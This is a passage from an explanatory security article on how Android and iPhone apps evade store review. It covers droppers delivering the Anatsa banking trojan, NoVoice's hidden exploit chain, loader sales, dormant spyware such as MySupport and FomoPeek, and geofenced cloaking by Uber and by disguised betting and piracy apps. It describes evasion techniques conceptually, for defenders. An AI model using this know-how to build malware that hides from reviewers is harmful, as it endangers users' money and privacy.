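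This would have stopped the downloader, but probably not SMS Bloxer. A script that runs in a web view reaches the phone as data, so the app never asks Android to load code. But the functions the script calls must already be in the app, and Poeplau and colleagues thought a verifier might notice that a text-message blocker had an unused ability to copy photos. Percoco thought a reviewer would probably miss it. Neither team tested this with actual reviewers.

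### What Google changed

Google stopped relying on automated review alone within a few years. In March 2015 it announced that a team of people had begun, some months earlier, to review apps before publication. Human reviewers can use an app in ways that a five-minute automated run does not, but like Bouncer, they cannot see code that the developer has not yet put on her server.

Android now restricts loaded code in two main ways. Since Android 10 (2019), apps built for that version or later cannot directly run program files stored in their own writable folders. Since Android 14 (2023), apps built for that version or later must mark any code file they load while running as read-only, or Android won't load it. The read-only rule makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with the files of an honest developer's app, which was the danger in the 9.25% of apps. It does much less against a dishonest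 developer, who can download their own code, mark the file read-only and load it.

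## Apps that download malicious code after installation

The Santa Barbara team's downloader only fetched code that opened a browser. Criminals use the same method in apps that security researchers call droppers. A dropper looks harmless, but once it is on a phone it installs or loads malware, called its payload. New droppers carrying the banking trojan Anatsa, also known as TeaBot, have appeared on Google Play year after year.

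A banking trojan is malware that poses as something useful in order to steal from bank accounts. Anatsa, one such trojan, first appeared in 2020. Its operators can record what victims type, show them fake login pages, and control their phones remotely to make payments.

### From document reader to bank account

Anatsa's operators publish ordinary tools, often document readers, that work as advertised. *Android Document Readers and Deception*, published by the security firm Zscaler in August 2025, describes what happens when a user opens one. The app contacts the operators' server, looks for signs that it is running on an emulator, and checks the phone's model. If the server does not reply or the phone fails the checks, the app shows only a file manager, and a reviewer whose test phone failed would see nothing else.

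On a phone that passes, the document reader downloads Anatsa, a separate app, and presents it as an update to itself. If the user accepts, Anatsa requests access to Android's accessibility service, which exists to help people with disabilities and lets an app read the screen and press buttons on the user's behalf. If she agrees, Anatsa uses this access to grant itself its other permissions. It can then read and receive text messages, which banks often use to send security codes, and draw windows on top of other apps.

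Anatsa then checks which financial apps are on the phone and downloads matching false log-in pages. When the user opens a bank's app, the false page appears over it and sends whatever the user types to the operators. Zscaler counted 831 financial apps on the target list, up from about 650 in earlier campaigns, and the list now covers Germany, South Korea and some cryptocurrency platforms. At the time, Anatsa could attack fewer apps than it listed, because many of the false pages were incomplete or missing. The page for Robinhood, an American share-trading app, showed only a notice of scheduled maintenance.

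Zscaler treated the maintenance notice as unfinished work. The Dutch security firm ThreatFabric, in *Anatsa Targets North America; Uses Proven Mobile Campaign Process* (2025), treated the same kind of notice as a deliberate trick. The notice hides what the operators are doing in the bank's app, and a customer who believes the bank is under maintenance is less likely to call. Both firms may be right, since a placeholder also delays the victim.

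### Three ways to deliver a payload

A dropper can load the payload inside itself or install it as a second app. The developer can also publish a clean first version and add the malicious part in an update. Anatsa's operators have used all three methods, often in combination.

When a dropper loads code inside itself, that code runs in the dropper's sandbox with the dropper's permissions, and the user sees no request to install anything. But the dropper must request any permissions the payload needs, and a reviewer can see those requests. According to Zscaler, Anatsa's operators loaded their payload this way before they switched to installing it directly.

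The second app that a dropper installs has its own permissions, which it requests after store review, and it stays on the phone if the user deletes the dropper. But Android asks the user to approve the installation, so the dropper presents it as an update. Kaspersky's *Overview of Google Play threats sold on the dark web* describes droppers that keep showing the request until the user accepts. They may then block the dropper's real features until the user grants the second app its permissions.

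Android 13 made it harder for apps from outside a store to use the accessibility service. ThreatFabric's *Anatsa Trojan Returns* (2024) reported that every dropper in Anatsa's latest campaign could get around this restriction.

The same report describes a phone cleaner that ThreatFabric found in November 2023. At first it contained no malicious code, but it asked to use the accessibility service, supposedly to "hibernate draining apps". A week after its release, an update let the service press the buttons needed to install Anatsa once the server sent instructions. The new code ran only on Samsung phones with Android 13 whose network was in one of seven places, including Germany, Spain and Hong Kong. ThreatFabric thought the operators had so far tested it only on Samsung phones.

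Another dropper, a file reader aimed at North America, stayed clean for longer. It was published on 7 May 2025, according to Secure Blink's *Anatsa banking trojan expands to North America via Google Play dropper apps*. The malicious update came on 24 June, disguised as a "PDF Update". By then the app was climbing the US chart of free tools, where it reached the top three. Google removed it on 1 July, after more than 50,000 downloads.

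Cyber Security News' *Fake Document Reader On Google Play With 10K Downloads Installing Anatsa Malware* attributes the success of this tactic to Google's scans, which it says focus on an app's first version. This can be only part of the explanation, because Google also checks updates, and the malicious update passed those checks with code that fetched Anatsa from a server. The weeks when the app was clean also let the operators build up users, since good ratings and a place in the charts attract more people. Those who already have the app mostly receive the malicious update automatically.

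### The campaigns and their numbers

| Period | Droppers | Downloads | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | six | over 130,000 in total | ThreatFabric |
| November 2023 to February 2024 | five | over 100,000 in total | ThreatFabric |
| June 2025 | one file reader | over 50,000 | ThreatFabric |
| August 2025 | several document readers | over 50,000 each for many of them | Zscaler |
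| April 2026 | one file reader | over 10,000 | Zscaler, in Cyber Security News |

These figures count dropper downloads, which outnumber infections. Some users will have refused the false update, some had phones that the dropper rejected, and some deleted the app while it was still clean. No report gives the number of people who lost money.

The most quoted figure, more than 19 million installs, covers 77 malicious apps that Zscaler reported to Google in 2025. Some press reports attributed them all to Anatsa, but they came from several malware families, including Joker and Harly, and Zscaler noted a sharp rise in adware. It did not say how many of the installs were Anatsa's. A year earlier, according to BleepingComputer, Zscaler had found that Anatsa and another banking trojan, Coper, together made up 3% of malicious downloads from Google Play. The same share of 19 million would be 570,000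 installs for the two combined, though the mix of families had changed by 2025.

The method is still in use. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics* reports a PDF reader on Google Play that delivered Anatsa through a fake update, possibly the same app that Zscaler found in April. A growing share of Kaspersky's users also encountered droppers, partly because criminals now pack some banking trojans inside droppers and Kaspersky counts these as droppers.

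### NoVoice

Anatsa needs the victim to approve an installation and grant access to the accessibility service, but malware that Google removed in 2026 needed the victim only to open an app. *Operation NoVoice*, Zahid's original research for the security firm McAfee, traced this malware to more than 50 apps on Google Play with at least 2.3 million downloads. The apps were cleaners, games and photo tools that worked as advertised and asked for no unusual permissions.

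The operators put their code into the start-up routine of Facebook's developer kit, which many legitimate apps include. When the user opened the app, this code read a picture in the app's files. An encrypted program followed the marker that ends the image, where image viewers stop reading, so the picture displayed normally. The first part of NoVoice was therefore in the file that Google reviewed, unlike an Anatsa payload stored on a server. Encryption hid what the program did, but a static check might still have flagged the extra data in the picture.

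The program then ran 15 checks, including checks for emulators, debugging tools and phones in Beijing or Shenzhen. If any check failed, it stopped. Otherwise it sent the server a description of the phone, including its processor and the date of its last security patch. The server sent back attack programs chosen for that phone. Zahid recovered 22 of them, which exploited Android flaws patched between 2016 and 2021.

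A successful attack gave NoVoice full control of the phone. It replaced one of Android's core libraries, so every app the user opened also ran the attackers' code. Neither the sandbox nor the permission system could restrict that code. The one task Zahid recovered copied WhatsApp's keys and account data, which would let an attacker continue the victim's session on another phone. On phones with Android 7 or older, even a factory reset did not remove NoVoice.

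According to TechRepublic's *Android Alert* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that phones with security updates from May 2021 or later were safe from the attack. Zahid agreed that these phones were safe from the attack programs he had recovered, but warned that they might have received payloads he had not seen. In a shorter notice, McAfee said it was unclear how many devices the malware had affected. Infection rates were highest in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Algeria, India and Kenya, where many people use older phones that no longer get updates. Google removed the apps and banned the developers' accounts after McAfee reported them.

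### What reviewers can still see

A dropper keeps its payload out of the store, but the submitted file can still reveal it through the permissions it requests, the code it uses to load or install other code, and the servers it contacts. Dropper developers have tried to hide all three.

Droppers on Google Play used to be easiest to spot by their permissions, because they asked for the accessibility service themselves and used it to install the payload without the user's help. ThreatFabric says this became less common after 2017, when Google began to require apps to explain why they needed the service. Google later made developers get additional approval to publish such apps. Criminals responded with droppers that requested fewer permissions. In 2021 ThreatFabric attributed the "small footprint" of the latest droppers to Google's permission rules and counted more than 300,000 infections in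 four months, according to ITPro's *Over 300,000 Android users downloaded banking trojan malware*.

ThreatFabric's *Android Droppers* (2025) tested whether a dropper, a harmless-looking app that installs another app, could get past Google's scan. In some countries, Google was blocking the installation of apps from outside its store if they requested sensitive permissions, such as reading text messages. When the researchers tried to install an ordinary messaging app, the scan blocked it. They then built a dropper modelled on real ones, which the scan allowed, and it fetched the same messaging app when they pressed its "Update" button. A different check might still show a warning, but the user could dismiss it and continue. The test covered apps from outside Google Play, so it doesn't measure store review, but it shows a weakness in any check that judges an app by its own permissions, because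 the dangerous requests come later, from another app.

*Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) examined about 8,400 apps connected with stalkerware, which people install on someone else's phone to spy on them. At the extreme, 765 of these apps asked for no permissions and guided users through installing the real spyware and hiding it. Google's on-device scanner did not flag them.

A loader is harder to conceal than its payload, because the dropper has to contain code that fetches and runs the payload. An analyst can search a file for the names of Android's code-loading functions, but the droppers that ThreatFabric examined in 2024 didn't contain those names. They first downloaded a configuration file with the suspicious names in it, then a piece of code to install the payload, then the payload's address, and finally Anatsa itself. No stage looked very suspicious alone, and the operators could change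 the address if someone took the server down. By 2025 Anatsa's droppers also kept their text encrypted until they needed it. These methods don't hide the fact that an app may ask to install other apps, because Android makes the app declare this in its file, and a reviewer can ask why a document reader should need to.

Server addresses can also expose an app, so developers make them look ordinary. Some of the addresses that Zscaler linked to Anatsa's droppers ended like links to a privacy policy. NoVoice hid its download links in a field named as if it held a warning icon. But the April 2026 dropper fetched its payload over an unencrypted connection from a bare IP address, which is unusual for a document reader. A reviewer would see that request only if the dropper made it during the test. Cleanova, another app that Kaspersky found in 2026, downloaded its payload only if the user had come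 to it from certain sources, which a reviewer probably would not have done.

### The trade in droppers

A criminal with a banking trojan can buy a way to get it past Google's review. Kaspersky collected offers posted on nine underground forums between 2019 and 2023. The main product was a loader, a program the buyer inserts into a Google Play app to turn it into a dropper. Prices ran from $2,000 to $20,000 and averaged $6,975, with source code costing the most.

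One seller auctioned a loader's source code from $1,500, or $7,000 to buy it immediately. The seller claimed that the loader "uses minimum rights", could recognise emulators and Google's network, and checked every 60 seconds for a payload to install. Sellers also offered to publish the app for the buyer, and some sold Google developer accounts. CyberMaterial's *Android malware thrives on Google Play* reports that sellers guaranteed at least a week on Google Play, and that some promised 5,000 installs.

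At the prices Kaspersky reported, criminals could buy installs through ordinary Google advertisements for about $0.50 each. An average-priced loader and 10,000 installs would cost roughly $12,000, before the trojan and its servers. If the trojan robbed one user in 200, an average theft of $240 would cover that cost. False log-in pages cost $25 to $80 each, so a complete set for Anatsa's 831 targets would cost about $21,000 to $66,000. That may be one reason why so many of the pages were missing, though Anatsa's operators may write their own.

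The prices also give some indication of how much Google's review achieves. Criminals who did not need to pass it could have their malware hidden in a legitimate app for $50 to $100, then spread it through phishing messages or dubious websites. A loader for Google Play cost about $5,000 in the same comparison, at least 50 times as much. Kaspersky attributed the gap to the higher success rate of loaders, so part of the premium pays for users' trust in the store, and the rest presumably pays for getting past Google's review. These are asking prices from several years ago, in a market where some sellers cheat their customers, and no newer survey has replaced them.

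### How long droppers stay listed

The best measurement of how long these apps last in stores covers harmful apps in general. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) used records from Norton's phone security product on 11.7 million devices in 2019 and early 2020. It found that harmful apps stayed on Google Play for 77 days on average and on other Android stores for 34 days.

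The 77-day figure is based on the time between the first and last installations of each app by Norton's customers. It can therefore include a period before anyone knew the app was harmful, and it leaves out any time the app was listed before the first of these installations or after the last. The sample contains only apps that scanners eventually recognised as harmful, and it mixes adware with spyware and trojans.

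For a dropper with a clean first version, the time it stays in the store after the malicious update matters more than its total time there. The North American file reader was on Google Play for 55 days but spread Anatsa for only about a week, roughly what the sellers guaranteed. However, one of the droppers, a PDF reader, was still available when ThreatFabric published its findings in February 2024, according to Vumetric's *Anatsa Android malware downloaded 150,000 times via Google Play* (2024).

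Removing an app's store listing doesn't remove the app from phones that already have it. Norton's product could warn a user about a harmful app but could not delete it, and Shen and colleagues found that such apps stayed on the phone for an average of 24 days after detection. Droppers make cleanup harder because they install the malware as a separate app, so a user who deletes the malicious document reader still has Anatsa on her phone.

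## Apps that stay dormant until a code, a server or an update activates them

A dropper usually fetches its payload after review. Some developers instead put the harmful function in the app they submit, or in a later update that the store also inspects, and hide only the condition that activates it. This suits the iPhone, which runs only signed code. Reviewers can inspect the whole function, but they may not read the code closely enough to notice it, or may never trigger it.

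### What can activate a function

The simplest condition is a count of days since installation or of times the user has opened the app. A tester can move the phone's clock forward or open the app fifty times, but if she reinstalls it for each short test, the count restarts at zero and never reaches even ten uses, however many tests she runs. An analyst who reads the code would find the counter, but many legitimate apps also count uses or days, to ask for a rating or end a free trial. She has to follow the code to see what happens when the count reaches its limit.

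The condition can also be something the user does. According to Securelist (2025), the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, spyware called SparkCat reached both Google Play and the App Store as a component of other apps. It waited until the user opened a particular screen, typically a support chat, and then requested access to the phone's pictures. It searched them for seed phrases, the lists of words that let anyone who has them restore a cryptocurrency wallet and take the money. A reviewer who opened the chat would have seen the request but might have found it reasonable, since people often send screenshots to support staff.

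A remote switch lets the developer choose when an app's hidden behaviour starts. Ferra.ru's *Как мошеннические приложения могут обойти защиту Apple App Store* covers a 2022 investigation of seven Apple developer accounts that one developer in China apparently controlled. Most of the apps could take commands from a server, but did so only after Apple had approved them. The developer could then change the entire interface. One of the apps, a PDF reader, reached the list of most downloaded apps in the US Mac App Store and tricked people into paying for a subscription. All of the apps used the same password to decrypt the file that helped them mislead reviewers. An analyst who had found the password in one app could have searched other submissions for it.

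An update can also add the malicious function, as happened with some of Anatsa's droppers. In a 2025 advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, officials warned that spyware operators were adding malicious code to previously benign apps.

| Activator | What a reviewer sees when using the app | What else she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Days or number of uses | The advertised functions | Move the clock forward, or reopen the app many times |
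| An action by the user | The advertised functions, until she does the same thing | Open every screen |
| Remote switch | The advertised functions, and ordinary-looking contact with a server | Change a copy of the app so that the switch is on |
| Code given to a victim | The advertised functions, and perhaps a place to enter a code | Ask the developer for a code, or change a copy so that it accepts any code |
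| Update | The advertised functions | Compare the new code with the previous version |

Changing a copy of an app takes a skilled analyst who has a reason to choose that app. According to the German article *Staatliche Spionagesoftware*, Apple's review team must now handle about 378,000 submissions a week, more than twice the average for 2025.

### MySupport

The Italian spyware that got microphone access through an "audio test" relied on a code. Osservatorio Nessuno, the privacy group that analysed it, named it UltraMob. Its iPhone version, an app called MySupport, offered to help people in Italy find faults in their mobile network and calls. The group identified the maker as Robco, a Sicilian company whose business records, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), describe software for tapping phones and online communications. Italian law allows such tapping if a judge authorises it, and Robco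 appears to sell to government customers.

MySupport justified each permission with a feature the user could see working. Besides the audio test and the tools for removing duplicate contacts and pictures, it had a map of nearby phone masts, which gave it an obvious reason to ask for the user's location.

The spying functions stayed off until the user redeemed a code for a "Pro" version. According to Infobae's *Un 'spyware' italiano estuvo disponible en la App Store* (2026), the target first had to install and run an iOS shortcut, a small script that automates tasks on the phone. The researchers think the operators sent the codes by text message or gave them out over the phone. EDRi's *Inside Italy's low-cost spyware economy* describes a scheme used with other companies' low-cost Italian spyware, in which an internet provider, at the request of the police or a court, slows down the target's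 connection so that an offer of technical help seems genuine. A network-testing app would fit that pretext well.

Once active, MySupport could record sound around the phone, track its location and copy contacts, photos and videos. iOS normally suspends apps that are not on screen, so MySupport played a silent sound file to keep running. It stopped recording whenever someone unlocked the phone, so the user would not notice the microphone indicator. The operators could also switch the spyware off remotely by sending the phone a notification, according to Clubic's *Un spyware est resté six mois sur l'App Store*.

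### Why a code leaves few witnesses

The researchers told 404 Media that they saw the code as a way to "target a specific user". As quoted in Engadget's *A spyware app was reportedly on the App Store for six months*, they thought it kept the spyware from activating for everyone who downloaded the app. This limits the number of victims, which may matter to a company whose customers have permission to watch only one person.

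It also limits how many people could notice anything wrong. MySupport had fewer than 5,000 users. If the operators had given codes to 20 of them, the rest would have had a working network tool and nothing to complain about. Apple's reviewers, and any security researcher who installed the app out of curiosity, would also have seen only the network tool.

Testers could not realistically have guessed the code either, unless it was very short. An eight-character code of letters and digits has 36^8 possible combinations, or about 2.8 trillion. At one guess a second, trying them all would take nearly 90,000 years.

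According to Clubic, it is unclear whether the code helped MySupport pass review. The code probably explains why using the app revealed nothing, but the spying functions were still in the submitted file. An iPhone app that plays or records sound in the background has to declare this in its file, so a reviewer could have asked why a call-quality test needed background audio. The privacy policy named a company that the researchers could not find among active businesses, and a reviewer could have checked this without examining the software.

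Apple had its best chance to catch the app with the last version, 1.1.7, dated 30 September. It contained code to escape the sandbox through a flaw in iOS and read WhatsApp's database. Apple had fixed that flaw in August, and by then it was public, according to TuttoTech's *UltraMob è lo spyware italiano che è riuscito a infiltrarsi nell'App Store* (2026). The code could therefore work only on phones that had not been updated. Apple approved this version. A static check for known attacks might have caught the code, unless the developer had scrambled that part.

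### How investigators exposed it

The researchers had evidence from outside the store. Robco did not offer UltraMob's Android version on Google Play. It spread through copies of Italian phone companies' support pages and a fake lottery site. The iOS and Android versions reported to the same servers, and Robco had a test system on the server that held the fake pages. MySupport's publisher, which no longer existed, had shared an administrator with Robco. No single submission to Apple would have revealed these connections.

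According to Osservatorio Nessuno's timeline, as given by Freedom Bunker, the app's first version appeared on 2 April 2026. The researchers contacted Apple on 1 October with help from Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who investigates spyware at Amnesty International. Apple removed the app on 7 October, 188 days after it first appeared, although Engadget and some other outlets put the removal in September. Kristina Balaam of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reviewed both versions and confirmed the findings. An article by 404 Media made the case public on 30 November.

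The software developer Michael Tsai believes the App Store contains many more of these dormant apps. In *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store* (2026), he argued that otherwise the people who find them must be very lucky or have examined a large part of the store, and he thought neither likely. Heer replied that a typical user who downloads an app at random is still unlikely to encounter spyware. Both claims can be true, since most apps have few users.

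But Tsai's inference works best when people find apps by looking through the store without leads. An investigator who can follow a surveillance company's servers to its app doesn't need luck or a large sample, so MySupport alone is weak evidence of how many others exist. His argument is stronger for the scams that hobbyists keep finding near the top of the charts.

### FomoPeek

FomoPeek, an iPhone app for following cryptocurrency transactions, used the same kind of concealment, with a server instead of a code controlling the hidden behaviour. It attracted users partly because they did not have to connect a wallet or enter a seed phrase, so it seemed to have nothing to steal. Protos' *Crypto-draining FomoPeek app was available on Apple store for a week* suggests that promotion by cryptocurrency influencers may have brought it downloads.

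Version 1.0 was clean, according to an analysis by the cryptocurrency security firm SlowMist. Version 1.1, released on 9 September 2026, added two harmful modules. They remained in version 1.2, released on 12 September, and version 1.3 removed them on 17 September. One module was a kit for attacking the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. It chose among eight methods based on the phone model and iOS version, according to iProUP's *Aplicación de la App Store escondía código capaz de espiar tu iPhone*. If an attack succeeded, the app could leave its sandbox, decrypt stored passwords and read other apps' files.

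The modules appear to have been in the version that Apple distributed, not fetched later. Adrian reports in *FomoPeek-Schadcode in offizieller iPhone-App* that SlowMist inferred this because the same Apple developer identity had signed both the app and the modules, and because the downloaded files carried the App Store's own encryption data. Apple's reviewers would therefore have received the modules with the app.

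FomoPeek fetched the encrypted address of its server from Bitbucket, a site where programmers store code. It then sent details of the phone to that server and requested instructions. The server's reply determined which data the app collected and whether it attacked at all. The attack was switched off when SlowMist first tested the app. A reviewer who ran the app at such a time would have seen an unusual exchange with a server, but no attack.

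SlowMist's researchers then activated the attack in an isolated environment. The app received a list of 19 target apps, including wallets and note-taking apps, and uploaded the data from Apple Notes, where some people keep their seed phrases. The test did not show which users' data the app had taken.

The amount stolen is also uncertain. A wallet linked to the attacker received 579,984 USDT, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. SlowMist cautioned that this was everything the address had received, not a confirmed total for FomoPeek. Some of it may have come from other thefts, and the attacker may have used other addresses.

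SlowMist and the cryptocurrency exchange OKX began investigating FomoPeek because people reported missing money. These reports helped investigators expose the app within days, whereas MySupport lasted six months. But FomoPeek 1.3 was already out when the exchange Binance warned its users on 19 September, so anyone who examined the current version would have found it clean. Updating or deleting the app could not recover data it had already sent.

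A reviewer could have seen the most by comparing version 1.1 with 1.0, because the update added two large functions unrelated to following transactions. The code also contained the name "DarkSwordStrategy", which matches a set of iOS attacks that researchers had documented in March. The shared name doesn't prove that the same people wrote both, but a simple text search could have found it if it was readable in the submitted file.

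### Honest switches and Apple's rule

A store could not simply reject every app whose behaviour a server can change, because honest developers also use remote switches to test or withdraw features, compare two designs, follow different laws in different countries, or open a seasonal event on the right day. Google's Firebase Remote Config service lets developers change an app's behaviour and appearance without an update.

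Epic Games used the same mechanism in a commercial dispute with Apple. In August 2020 it remotely switched on its own payment option in the iPhone version of its game Fortnite, against Apple's rules. Apple had already approved the version containing the option, but Epic had not told the reviewers about it. Apple removed the game within hours, and in the lawsuit that followed Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Epic had broken its contract. Nobody accused Epic of spreading malware, but Apple's reviewers had faced the same problem as the reviewers of FomoPeek.

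Apple's App Review Guidelines focus on disclosure. They forbid "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and require an app's functions to be clear to users and reviewers. Developers must describe new functions specifically in the submission notes and give reviewers access to those functions. A remote switch is acceptable under these rules if the developer says what it turns on and lets reviewers try it. Google Play has a similar ban on hidden and dormant features.

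The rule fits spyware better than a rule about data collection would. Ó Cearbhaill told 404 Media that there is no very clear line between what some legitimate but intrusive apps collect and what a spyware operator wants. A navigation app may record location all day with the user's knowledge. MySupport, by contrast, concealed what it did, and Apple confirmed to 404 Media that it removed the app for hidden code that could collect data without disclosure.

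The rule also means Apple does not have to prove intent. A concealed recorder that stops when the owner unlocks the phone is much harder to explain as a mistake than a planted overflow. But Apple can apply the rule only to a function it has found, and a developer who intends to spy on people will not list that function in the notes.

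## Apps that behave differently for reviewers

MySupport's codes suited spyware aimed at a few people, but a gambling or piracy business needs thousands of customers and can't give each of them a code. Cloaking suits these businesses better because it hides the real service only from people who might be reviewers.

### How an app sorts its users

When someone opens a cloaked app, the app or its server uses information about the session to assess whether the person could be a reviewer, then shows one of two versions. Most of the apps in this section check the phone's internet address. An iPhone app needs the user's permission to read the phone's exact location, but every server receives the address of whatever contacts it, and commercial databases match addresses to countries and often to companies. The app can also use the phone's language, the date, the age of the user's account, the link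 that led the user to the app, or the clues that reveal an emulator.

The developer can afford to be cautious. Let q be the probability that a session belongs to a reviewer, g the developer's gain from showing the hidden face to a real user, and L her loss if a reviewer sees it. Showing it pays if

(1 − q) × g > q × L, which means q < g / (g + L)

If a user is worth $1 to a developer and losing the app would cost $10,000, the developer profits on average from showing the hidden behaviour only when the chance that the user is a reviewer is below about one in 10,000. Before publication, almost everyone who opens the app works for the store, so the developer does best to hide the behaviour from everyone. After publication, customers in one country may outnumber the reviewers there by far more than 10,000 to one.

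### Uber's boundary around Apple's headquarters

In April 2017, a *New York Times* profile of Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, revealed that the ride-hailing company had hidden part of its app from people at one particular place. Uber had been secretly tagging iPhones so that it could recognise a phone even after the owner had deleted the app and erased the device. According to BetaNews, which quotes the profile, the tagging helped Uber detect fraud in China, where it paid drivers bonuses for taking more rides. Some drivers opened dozens of false passenger accounts on each phone, requested rides and accepted the requests themselves.

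Apple's rules forbade such tagging because its chief executive, Tim Cook, believed that erasing an iPhone should remove every trace of its owner's identity. Kalanick told his engineers to "geofence" Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, by drawing a virtual boundary around it. Uber then hid the tagging code from anyone inside the boundary, according to the passage that 9to5Mac quotes. Apple engineers who examined the app elsewhere could still find the code, which is probably how the company found out.

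Cook summoned Kalanick in early 2015. The *Times*, quoted in The Loop's *Tim Cook threatened to kick Uber out of the App Store* (2017), reported that Uber had by then deceived Apple for months. Cook told Kalanick he had heard that Uber was "breaking some of our rules" and demanded that it stop or leave the App Store, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's Tim Cook reportedly threatened Travis Kalanick with pulling Uber*. Kalanick gave in. After the profile appeared, Uber denied that it had tracked people who deleted its app and described the tagging as fraud prevention (Lui, 2017, *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*).

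Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, developers who trick the review process face removal and expulsion. Miller lost his account within hours over a stock ticker that had harmed nobody. Uber stayed in the App Store after one meeting, and the public heard nothing about it for two years. In the formula, L was smaller for Uber because many iPhone owners would have missed its app.

### Pirated apps and films

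*Pirated iOS App Store's Client Successfully Evaded Apple iOS Code Review*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes an app called Happy Daily English, which reached the App Store on 30 October 2015. When opened, the app contacted the developer's server. If the phone's IP address was outside mainland China, the server returned a "not found" error and the app offered English lessons. In mainland China, the app became an unofficial app store offering free, probably pirated iPhone apps.

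Unit 42 didn't know where Apple's reviewers worked, but it pointed out that the developer could have switched off the server's page during review, so that even a reviewer in China would have seen only lessons. But the submitted file also included code that imitated Apple's iTunes and Xcode, and the app's name changed from the one in the store to XY Helper once it was on a phone. Comparing the two names would have given Apple a reason to look closer.

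The app stayed in the store for 112 days before a user described it on a Chinese developers' forum. Unit 42 reported it to Apple the same day, and Apple removed it within about a day. Unit 42 found no malicious function, but the app asked some users for their Apple passwords, and the researchers could not determine whether it passed them on.

Collect Cards, an iPhone app that appeared to organise photos and videos, used the same method to hide pirated films and series. 9to5Mac's *Pirate streaming app for iOS tricked App Store Review to get approved* reports that the app had been available for more than a year when it became the second most downloaded free app in Brazil in July 2024. Users there saw a catalogue of pirated titles from Netflix, Disney+ and Apple's own streaming service, while users in the United States saw the photo organiser.

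9to5Mac then analysed the code and found that the app waits a few seconds after its first opening before looking up the country, region and city of the phone's IP address (*A deep dive into how developers trick App Store review*, 2024). The site thought the pause kept Apple's automated checks from detecting anything unusual. When the site made its own connection appear to come from San José, California, the catalogue never appeared. The developers could also change the app after approval with CodePush, a Microsoft tool that many honest developers use to update parts of an app without a new submission.

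Apple removed Collect Cards after the first article. Within weeks 9to5Mac found several nearly identical apps in the store under other developer accounts, so the removal had little effect on the operators.

### Betting apps in Brazil

Two years later, people in Brazil noticed crudely made games with animal icons near the top of the store's Navigation, Travel and Weather charts. The country's top weather app was PotatoPlot Puzzle, a game about growing potatoes. 9to5Mac's *Investigation reveals dozens of disguised gambling apps on the App Store* (2026) identified more than 60 apps that matched their screenshots almost anywhere in the world but showed a betting platform when opened from a Brazilian IP address. Notebookcheck later put the number at nearly 100.

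iPhoneAddict's *App Store : plein d'applications cachent des plateformes de paris au Brésil* summarises how the operators worked. A public collection of files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave instructions for producing such apps in bulk with an AI programming tool, which made a few harmless screens, a name and an icon for each. A remotely controlled router then chose between those screens and outside content according to the user's location. The apps were each about 15 megabytes and had never received an update. Each came from a developer account with no other app, and their privacy policies were similar or identical.

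Each account had only one app, so banning an account would not have affected the other apps. The lack of updates may also have protected the apps, because an update sends an app back to the reviewers. The instructions recommended using different internal names for each app's start-up and configuration code so that reviewers would not connect the apps. Tsai's *Hidden Gambling Apps in Brazilian App Store* quotes the investigation's finding that the App Store still connected them, because the "You Might Also Like" lists on several of the apps led to other suspicious apps more often than to genuine ones. If those lists depend on what the same people download, renaming the code would not affect them.

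In 2019 Trend Micro, a security firm, found disguised betting apps among the top 100 apps in China's App Store, one with 440,000 ratings. SoyaCincau's *More secret iOS gambling apps have been found hidden in puzzle games* (2021) reported casinos inside apps that opened as ordinary puzzle games in the United States.

### Arriving through an advert

An app can also sort people by how they found it. The link in an advert can carry a label that lets the developer see which advert brought a new user. Reviewers who receive the app from the store's queue have no such label, and neither do researchers who find it by searching the store. Cleanova, the dropper that Kaspersky found in 2026, chose its victims in a similar way.

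In November 2026, *Wired* reported on more than 400 apps and web domains that it connected with one Chinese organisation, according to the summary in TecStudio's *App Store e Google Play liberaram apps com deepfake sexual e violento* (2026). The apps posed as language tutors, fitness trainers or, in one case, a tool for dressing up pets in photos. After approval, the operators' server could open a hidden web page in the app, where users paid to turn photos of real people into sexual images and videos, some of them violent. One trigger was that the user had installed the app after clicking an advert for this service on Facebook or Instagram.

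Many of the apps had been in Apple's and Google's stores for at least a year. Apple removed 19 after *Wired* contacted it, but it is unclear what share of the network this represents, because the 400 include websites. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acted against more than 10,000 advertising accounts. Apple said that the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers had later replaced the web content. It also said that it had recently strengthened its protections, but gave no details.

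The operators advertised the hidden service in thousands of videos. A reviewer who installed the app by clicking one of them would have had a good chance of seeing what the customers saw.

### When a regional difference is lawful

Honest apps also behave differently between countries, so the technology does little to distinguish them from disguised ones. Earlier in 2026, for example, Apple had begun admitting betting apps to its Brazilian store if the operator held a government licence, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple opens Brazil App Store to licensed betting apps*. Such an app could properly offer bets in Brazil and refuse them elsewhere, because Apple knew what the app did and could check the licence.

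The government then banned online betting, and both stores removed the licensed apps on 6 October. Folha de Pernambuco's *Apple e Google removem bets de suas lojas de aplicativos* found that most copies still on people's phones now sent users to a page with information about refunds. The operators had used the kind of remote control found in the disguised apps to change what approved apps did in one country overnight, but the law required this change and everybody could see it.

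As with any remote switch, the difference between honest and disguised apps is whether the developer has told the store. Where the developer draws a geographic boundary can also be evidence. A boundary at a national border often has a legal explanation, but no law treated passengers differently inside Apple's headquarters. MacTech's *Brazil's MJSP wants to know how Apple and Google make sure minors* (2026) reported that Brazil's justice ministry had asked the two companies in July to explain how they distinguish simulated betting from real betting, including where developers hide or change features after approval. Many of the disguised apps had age ratings that admitted children.

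### Testing as an ordinary user

| App | What a tester would have needed to see the hidden face |
|---|---|
| Uber | To examine the app outside the boundary around Apple's headquarters |
| Happy Daily English | An address in mainland China, at a time when the server's page was on |
| Collect Cards | An address in Brazil and more than a few seconds, perhaps after approval |
| Betting apps | An address in Brazil |
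| Deepfake apps | Probably an installation through the operators' advert, after approval |

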